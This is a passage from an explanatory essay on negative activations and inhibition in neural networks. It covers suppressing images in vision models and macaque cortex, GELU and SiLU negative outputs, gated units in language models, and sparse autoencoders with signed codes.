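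The scores also depend on which earlier layer we use. If we compute them at the inputs instead of the hidden units, x1 and x2 each contribute −1, because a small increase in either has an effect of +1 per unit through h1 and −2 per unit through h2. E+ is then 0 and E− is 2, so the scores no longer show the tension, although the network and the input are the same.

### What a negative bias filters out

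A negative weight cancels interference in proportion to the strength of its source, while a negative bias subtracts a fixed amount and so removes only small false signals. In the first section's pentagon of five features, when only one feature is present, the output units of its two neighbours each receive about 0.31, which a bias of −0.31 removes.

The filter fails when interference adds up. Number the corners from 1 to 5, and suppose only features 1 and 3 are present. The unit for feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each. After the bias, it outputs 0.31, even though feature 2 is absent. The units for features 1 and 3 each get 1 from their own feature and −0.81 from the other, which leaves 0.19. That is below the threshold, so they output zero, even though their features are present.

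The bias also removes weak true signals. A feature present alone at a strength of 0.3 gives its own unit a sum of 0.3, which isn't enough to make the unit fire. Elhage and colleagues' networks could tolerate both kinds of error because their features were sparse. When each of five independent features is present 10% of the time, any given pair is present together on only 1% of inputs.

Negative interference has very little effect on a unit with a threshold above zero. If the unit's pre-activation is −1 when nothing relevant is present, an unrelated feature can lower it to −6 and the output stays at zero.

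### Do many units react to the same images?

In a trained image classifier, nobody knows in advance which contributions are necessary and which are interference. Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that a feature stored across many units should produce large opposing contributions in many later units at once. They took 20 units per layer of InceptionV1, collected the images with the largest contributions for each, and measured how far the collections differed:

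U = (number of different images in all the collections) / (number of units × images per unit)

U is 1 if no two units share an image and 0.05 if all 20 units share the same collection. For the images that activated units most, U stayed near 1 in every layer. For the images with the largest contributions, it fell substantially in the deeper layers, as predicted.

The images that ranked among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units tended to show one clear thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. The researchers take this as a sign of superposition, because a more ordinary reason for many units to react to the same image would be that it contained many different objects.

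Another possible reason is that contributions grow with the activations they are computed from, so an image that strongly activates the earlier layer gets large contributions for nearly every unit. Dividing by the layer's total activation would help rule this out. Many late units may also actually help tell dog faces apart, because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. Shared features would excite these units, and features of the wrong breed would suppress them.

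The result also depends on how the images are ranked. Adding up the absolute values of the contributions gives 7 both for two contributions of 4 and −3 and for a hundred contributions of 0.07. Taking the square root of the sum of squares gives 5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Ranking by this second measure puts less weight on effects spread thinly over many units, and U fell less when it was used. That is consistent with superposition but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

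### What the related breeds can and can't settle

Hesse and colleagues found that features of related breeds suppress a channel, which seems to contradict the arbitrary pairs in InceptionV1's late layers, but the evidence is uneven. The related breeds come from a few published examples with hand-picked patches, while the experiment with people tested 15 features per layer but used only one least activating crop for each feature.

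Both can also be right about the same image. A photograph of a Leonberger has fur and ears that could excite a Border Collie channel, along with other features that suppress it more strongly. The example unit behaves this way at (3, 4), where E+ is 6 and E− is 12. Its pre-activation is −7, lower than at (0, 1), but the unit would output 5 without the negative weight. The selection rule for tense images would leave out this input because its pre-activation is too far below zero. Computing E+ for a unit's least activating images would show whether the negative weights change the unit's output on them.

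The pasting experiments in effect created tense images, by putting a suppressing patch into a photograph that strongly excited the unit. Hesse and colleagues also ran the test at the end of a convolutional block in each of the four stages of ResNet-50:

| Stage | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| second | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| third | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
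| fourth | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Suppression was strong at both ends of the network and weaker in the middle. The suggested explanation is that the absence of simple patterns is informative in early layers, that middle layers mostly build features from what is present, and that absence matters again when the network has to decide between classes. The measurements leave out what the skip connections add, so suppression in the middle stages may be stronger than the table shows.

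People could guess the suppressing image in InceptionV1's first layer, which is consistent with a strong effect early on. They couldn't guess it in late layers, even though suppression in ResNet-50 was strongest there. Interference could explain this, since an unrelated feature that shares dimensions with the unit's own feature can lower the unit's value as much as a related breed can. Either interference or a related feature should therefore produce a strong drop and large opposing contributions.

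Removing a Border Collie channel's negative weights would help show whether they exist to separate similar classes or mainly to cancel interference. In the first case, the channel should start to fire on Leonbergers and other similar dogs. In the second, the new false responses should be scattered over unrelated images.

### Neurons with room to fall

In one study of macaques, the least activating images do seem informative. Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, a later area, while the animals looked at photographs. They trained networks to predict each neuron's firing and used these "digital twins" to search more than a million images for the ones predicted to make the neuron fire most and least.

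Some neurons barely fired except in response to a few images. Others fired at a moderate rate even when the monkey saw a plain grey screen, and images could raise or lower that rate. In this second group, the least activating images resembled one another more than random images did for all 168 neurons in V4 and 281 of 315 in V1. A similar pattern appeared in three visual areas of mice.

The predictions held for photographs the animals had seen. In neurons with a raised baseline, the photograph the model ranked lowest was associated with firing below baseline. In the nearly silent neurons, the model could identify the most activating photograph but not the least activating one, because most photographs already left their firing close to zero.

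Franke and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between what excites a neuron and what suppresses it. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) also reports V4 neurons with both preferred and "anti-preferred" images, again with no consistent relationship between the two sets and no discernible difference in their image statistics. So suppressing images can have a clear theme that nobody could guess from the exciting ones. The experiment with InceptionV1 leaves that possibility open.

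Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested whether that theme can be described in words. A language model described what each neuron's 15 least activating images had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. The new pictures drove 97.6% of neurons in V4 below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images, but only 56% in V1, perhaps because fine patterns are hard to describe in words. These responses were predicted by the same digital twins used to select the original images, so any errors in the twins could affect both steps.

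Both reviewers praised the work by Franke and colleagues, but one had substantial reservations. The digital twins predicted only about half of the V4 neurons well enough to use, which the reviewer thought could cast doubt on the V4 results. Giving all images the same overall contrast doesn't rule out effects of contrast, because neurons don't respond linearly. Nobody had measured real responses to most of the million images. The reviewer also pointed out that earlier work had found suppression by specific natural images, and doubted that the new term was a major conceptual advance. In reply, Franke and colleagues softened the claim about contrast and expanded their discussion, but added no new analyses. They argue that restricting the study to well-predicted neurons protects its conclusions.

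### Does a unit's usual level decide?

A neuron with a raised baseline resembles the version of the example unit with a bias of +1, where x2 alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. The least activating input therefore shows an effect that later layers can use. Training can also adjust the negative weight when x2 is weak, even without x1. The objection to least activating images is therefore much weaker for such a unit.

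With a bias of −1, x2 can affect the output only when x1 is present to excite the unit. If x1 occurs in 1% of images, the negative weight can change the output in at most 1% of them, however common x2 is. Tense images are therefore better for studying a unit that is usually inactive, like the curve detector, while least activating images should suit the black-and-white detector in the same network.

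The nearly silent neurons in the cortex may have suppressing features too. Firing rates can't fall below zero, so inhibition can be missing from recordings just as it can from a ReLU's output. To reveal it, experimenters have to excite the neuron at the same time, as physiologists have long done in V1. A grating at a neuron's preferred orientation makes it fire, and adding a second grating at right angles, which produces a tense image, weakens the response.

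A unit's usual level therefore largely determines which inputs to look at. It doesn't by itself separate useful inhibition from interference, but it may affect which is more likely. Negative interference directly lowers the output of a unit that is usually active, so training should tend to reduce it. The same interference can remain in a unit that is usually far below its threshold, because it doesn't affect the output there. If so, least activating images should be more reliable evidence of useful inhibition in units that fire on most inputs. One could test this by sorting a layer's units by how often they fire and checking how often removing the weights from their strongest suppressors changes their output.

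## What changes when the activation function lets negative values through?

A ReLU unit below its threshold passes nothing to later layers. Most language models now use GELU or SiLU instead, smooth functions that output small negative numbers for some negative pre-activations. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers often still treat negative pre-activations as uninformative, a habit the paper traces to the ReLU. How much information they miss depends largely on how far below zero the pre-activation is.

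### A dip just below zero

Both functions multiply the pre-activation by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution is below z. The ReLU also multiplies z by a factor, but its factor jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0.

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
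| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.07 |
| −7 | 0 | −0.00000000001 | −0.006 |

GELU's lowest output is about −0.17, near z = −0.75, and SiLU's is about −0.28, near z = −1.28. Below these points, the factor multiplying z shrinks faster than z grows in size, so the output returns towards zero. GELU's output is within 0.01 of zero whenever z is below about −2.7, and SiLU's whenever z is below about −6.5. So among negative inputs, only those in a limited band below zero carry a signal, and the band is wider for SiLU.

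Even inside the band, the output doesn't determine the pre-activation. GELU outputs about −0.154 at both z = −0.5 and z = −1.05, so later layers receive about the same value in both cases.

The dip also changes what inhibition does. Suppose the example unit from the first section, z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 1, used GELU:

| Input (x1, x2) | z | ReLU output | GELU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −0.16 |
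| (0, 1) | −4 | 0 | −0.0001 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 0 | −0.05 |

When x1 is present, adding x2 lowers the output from 0.84 to −0.05. When x1 is missing, adding x2 lowers the pre-activation by 3 but raises the output from −0.16 to almost zero. Judged by its output, the unit encodes the absence of x2 in the first case and its presence in the second. A ReLU's output can stay the same when the pre-activation falls, but the two can never move in opposite directions.

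An analyst looking for the least activating input therefore has to choose between minimizing the pre-activation and minimizing the output. Of these four inputs, (0, 1) has the lowest pre-activation and (0, 0) has the lowest output.

The same distinction affects the patch experiments of Hesse and colleagues. For the vision transformer, which uses GELU, the averages with patches were −0.18 and −0.24. Both are below GELU's minimum output, so they can't be averages of GELU outputs and don't show how much the patches changed what any GELU unit sent to later layers.

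### A unit at −7

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe a unit that shows how little a very negative pre-activation can transmit. The unit is in a small language model trained on simple stories, with about 98% of its weights equal to zero. The unit's pre-activation averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Its highest values, from 3.5 to 3.9, occur on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered", and its lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, mostly on "is" and "are".

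The unit uses GELU, so it outputs about 3.7 on the speech verbs, practically zero on "is" and "are", and about −0.05 at its average pre-activation of −2.0. Its contribution to later layers is therefore smaller in magnitude on "is" than on an average token, and deleting the unit would barely change what those layers receive on "is".

The unit does output small negative values, but on more ordinary tokens. Its output is about −0.17, close to GELU's minimum, when z is one standard deviation above its average (z = −0.9), but only −0.003 when z is one standard deviation below (z = −3.1). A list of the tokens with the lowest z would therefore leave out the ones on which the unit's output is most negative.

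Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim get better evidence about the unit's negative weights from their main method, which sets one weight to zero at a time and records where the model's predictions change. They profiled the 20 strongest of the unit's 86 nonzero input weights. Six positive weights matter mainly on speech verbs, and three negative ones matter mainly on words such as "thought" and "believed". They suggest that such words share features with speech verbs and that the negative weights keep the unit from responding to those words.

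Suppose such a weight lowers the pre-activation z by 3. On "thought", it might lower z from 1.5 to −1.5 and the output from 1.40 to −0.10. On "is", it might lower z from −4 to −7, which changes the output by only 0.0001. As with tense images, a negative weight has most of its effect where something else excites the unit.

### Gated units and their four cases

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input:

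output = SiLU(g·x)·(u·x)

The lists g and u contain separate weights. The first sum, g·x, is the gate. It passes through SiLU, so it is the unit's pre-activation z. The second sum, u·x, has no activation function and can be any number. The output's sign depends on both:

| Gate, g·x | Second sum, u·x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 × 2 = 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 × (−2) = −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 × 2 = −0.54 |
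| −1 | −2 | −0.27 × (−2) = 0.54 |

A gated neuron's output is positive when its two weighted sums have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. If the gate used a ReLU, the output would be zero whenever the gate's sum was negative.

The outputs with a negative gate are smaller here, but they don't have to be. Although SiLU never goes below −0.28, the second sum can be any size. With a gate of −1 and a second sum of −20, the output is about 5.4, almost the same as in the first row. An analyst who records only the output can't tell these two states apart.

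Part of the sign is a matter of convention. Flipping the sign of every weight in u flips the sign of the unit's output on every input, but the next layer can cancel this by flipping the sign of its own weights on that unit, so the network computes exactly what it did before. No later layer can undo a sign flip in the gate g, because SiLU(−z) isn't −SiLU(z).

### Do language models use the negative side?

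Kong and colleagues tested whether language models use the negative side of the activation function by removing it from selected units. They chose Wasserstein neurons, the units in each layer whose pre-activations (weighted sums of inputs) are furthest from normally distributed. To find them, they ran Wikipedia text through a model, recorded each unit's pre-activation for every token, and rescaled these values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the values and a standard normal distribution, which is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to become normally distributed.

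These units tend to give very different values to similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measured this directly by dividing the difference between a unit's values on random pairs of inputs by the difference between the inputs. In every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of units by this measure largely coincided with the top 1% by Wasserstein distance, with 67% to 83% of the units in either list appearing in both.

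Neither measure takes the sign into account, but in models with GELU or SiLU the unusual part of the distribution lies mostly below zero. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, the example units have most of their values near zero and several distinct peaks on the negative side. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the main peak lies below zero and looks roughly normal, and any extra structure appears on the positive side. One would expect this if training develops structure only where later layers can receive it. However, the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ in more than their activation function.

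The intervention replaces z with max(0, z) in the selected units, just before the activation function, so only negative values change, and they become zero. In a gated unit, this sets the output to zero whenever the gate is negative. The same intervention would change nothing in a ReLU model.

One control applied the intervention to the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer. The other applied it to the units with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more of them until the model's perplexity rose as much as it had with the Wasserstein neurons. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

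Perplexity doubled when Kong and colleagues changed 2% of the units in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 5% in Qwen3 8B. Changing random units had much smaller effects. To match the damage from changing 1% of units, the second control needed about 35% of the units in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

They then tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP covers a broad range of grammar, while TSE concentrates on three kinds of dependency, such as agreement between subject and verb. Eight other benchmarks test reasoning, reading and general knowledge. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

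| Model and units changed | BLiMP | TSE | Average of the eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1% Wasserstein neurons | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama, matched control | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral, 1% Wasserstein neurons | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral, matched control | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen, 1% Wasserstein neurons | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen, matched control | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

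In Llama, only the Wasserstein intervention harmed grammar. On the other tests, it added about 4 points of error, while the matched control added about 11. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation. Mistral shows the same pattern, but in Qwen the Wasserstein intervention did more harm than the control on both measures, somewhat more on grammar and slightly more on the other tests.

Grammatical performance fell most on TSE, where Llama and Mistral dropped from about 84% to 55%, close to guessing. On the broader BLiMP, they lost only 4 to 5 points. These results are strong evidence that Llama and Mistral need the negative side of these units for certain dependencies, but weaker evidence that the negative side supports grammar in general. The matched control also changes a far larger share of each layer, so some of the difference in results may come from how concentrated the damage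 is.

### Small differences below zero

One Wasserstein neuron in Pythia 1.4B shows how a neuron could use negative values. Kong and colleagues formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens and looked for pairs with similar inputs but very different pre-activations. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. The top ten included the preposition "for" paired with the determiner "the".

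If one token has a pre-activation of −0.75 and another has −4, GELU outputs −0.17 for the first and almost zero for the second. A later layer can use this difference, which a ReLU would erase. But the outputs for two negative pre-activations can never differ by more than 0.17, and pre-activations of −4 and −7 would be indistinguishable.

This use of the band varies between models. In every Pythia layer but one, at least 30% of the most separated pairs for the units examined had two negative values. In Llama, pairs with one positive and one negative value were more common at every depth. Kong and colleagues found that zeroing the negative values did more damage in Llama layers with more negative pairs. They caution that the intervention itself partly produces this result, because it makes the two members of a negative pair identical.

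In Llama, replacing the curved positive part of SiLU with a straight line made very little difference. Removing the positive part did more harm than removing the negative part, so the positive side still carries most of the information. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs did the most harm, raising perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277 when applied to 2% of units.

Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign matters as well as the size, since reversing the sign leaves the size unchanged. Reversing the sign also moves each value twice as far from the original as setting it to zero does, so it should do some additional harm, though perhaps not this much.

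Setting a unit's negative values to zero could also do damage even if their variation carries no information. If z is about −1 on most tokens, SiLU gives a nearly constant −0.27, and the rest of the network may have adapted to that constant. Replacing each negative SiLU value with the unit's average negative value would test this, because it removes the variation but keeps their average.

### One label for each sign

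A unit whose output can be strongly negative needs a description of its most negative outputs as well as its highest ones. Arora and colleagues traced the units of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that contributed most to its answers to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Each unit in the resulting circuit has a plus or minus after its number, so a single unit can have one description for positive outputs and another for negative ones.

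Of the 23 units with especially meaningful descriptions selected for the Dallas question, 13 have a minus sign. A description of these 13 based on their highest outputs would cover the wrong side.

One of these neurons, in layer 23, has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues multiplied its output by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. On most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Here a negative output means that something is present. A strongly negative output usually comes from an open gate and a negative second sum, so it has little to do with the dip in SiLU.

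Arora and colleagues' attribution scores need careful reading in the dip, where SiLU falls as z rises. To trace contributions backwards, they treat SiLU as z times a constant, the value of σ(z) on the given input. At z = −2, the constant is 0.12, so an input that raises z is scored as if it raised the output. But the slope of SiLU there is about −0.09, so a small increase in z lowers the output. The scores divide the unit's output among its inputs, but they don't predict the effect of a small change.

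Researchers can also study the sign of a gated unit through its weights. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) multiply a unit's weight vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The highest and lowest scores show which tokens the vector points towards and away from. Since one vector often mixes several concepts, their method, ROTATE, searches for nearby directions that give extreme scores to only a few tokens. It then hides those tokens and searches again for more directions.

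Avrahamy and colleagues note that the gate's activation in a gated unit is mostly positive. When it is, the output has the same sign as u·x. Directions found in g should therefore predict when the unit fires at all, and directions found in u should predict whether it fires positively or negatively. When the gate is negative, the prediction from u has to be reversed.

In their main tests of a unit's inputs, they applied ROTATE only to g, though they say it works equally well on u. They had a language model write texts that matched a direction's description and texts that didn't, and counted the description as faithful if the matching texts gave the unit significantly higher maximum activations. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of descriptions passed, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions based on sparse autoencoders. Because the test only counts increases, a correct description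 of what makes a unit fire negatively would fail it.

### Why the sign means less with tanh

Some activation functions treat the two signs alike. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, runs from −1 to 1 and has the property tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Suppose c is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and compare two units:

| | Output at c = 1 | Output at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| tanh(2·c − 1) | 0.76 | −0.76 |
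| tanh(1 − 2·c) | −0.76 | 0.76 |

The first unit encodes the presence of the concept and the second encodes its absence, by the definition of encoded absence. But the two networks produce the same result on every input if the next layer gives these units opposite weights. Training can produce either network, so a positive output alone doesn't show whether the unit signals presence or absence.

Reversing the sign of a ReLU unit changes which information it discards, as Godfrey and colleagues showed. A ReLU unit has a built-in off state, and it fires when its output rises above 0. A tanh unit has no built-in off state, so the analyst has to find its usual output on inputs unrelated to the concept. If that output is near 0 and drops to −0.76 when a lamp appears, the negative output can reasonably be read as signalling the lamp. If the usual output is near 0.76, a drop to −0.76 could equally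 well signal the lamp or the loss of the usual surroundings.

Positive and negative activations can also stand for two different things. A tanh unit might output 0.76 for plural nouns, −0.76 for singular nouns and 0 for other words. It formally encodes the absence of singular nouns, but "plural or singular" describes it better.

### Sparse autoencoders with negative codes

The latents of most sparse autoencoders can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents with opposite directions to represent a contrast such as plural versus singular. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) removes this restriction. A common design, TopK, keeps the k latents with the highest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps the k with the largest absolute values. If the pre-activations are 3, −5, 1 and 2 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. One AbsTopK latent is positive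 for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

Zhu and colleagues trained dictionaries on four language models and report that AbsTopK reconstructed the models' internal states more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. In their table of results for six tasks at eight model layers, AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven, which contradicts their claim that it did better on every task. It had the best score at all eight layers on a task that removes an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, from a classifier. Latents that can represent both ends of a contrast are naturally suited to this task.

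Zhu and colleagues tested steering by using latents to make models behave more safely on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. AbsTopK's gains over TopK are modest, and the tables don't give error ranges.

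Some of AbsTopK's advantage may come from having more directions available. An AbsTopK dictionary can use each direction with either sign, so it offers up to twice as many as a TopK dictionary with the same number of latents. Comparing the AbsTopK dictionary with a TopK dictionary twice as large would show whether signed codes help for any other reason.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give another reason to allow negative codes. Separate training runs often produce different dictionaries and codes. Non-negative dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite latents, and these pairs make it harder to guarantee that the runs will agree.

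But signed codes bring back the ambiguity of tanh. Reversing the signs of a latent's encoder weights, bias and output direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so another training run could produce a latent that is negative for "man" and positive for "woman". Nelson and colleagues therefore count two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order and signs of their latents. A code of zero means only that the latent wasn't among the k largest, so a negative code for "woman" is different from the absence of "man". In a sentence that mentions neither, the latent could be zero.
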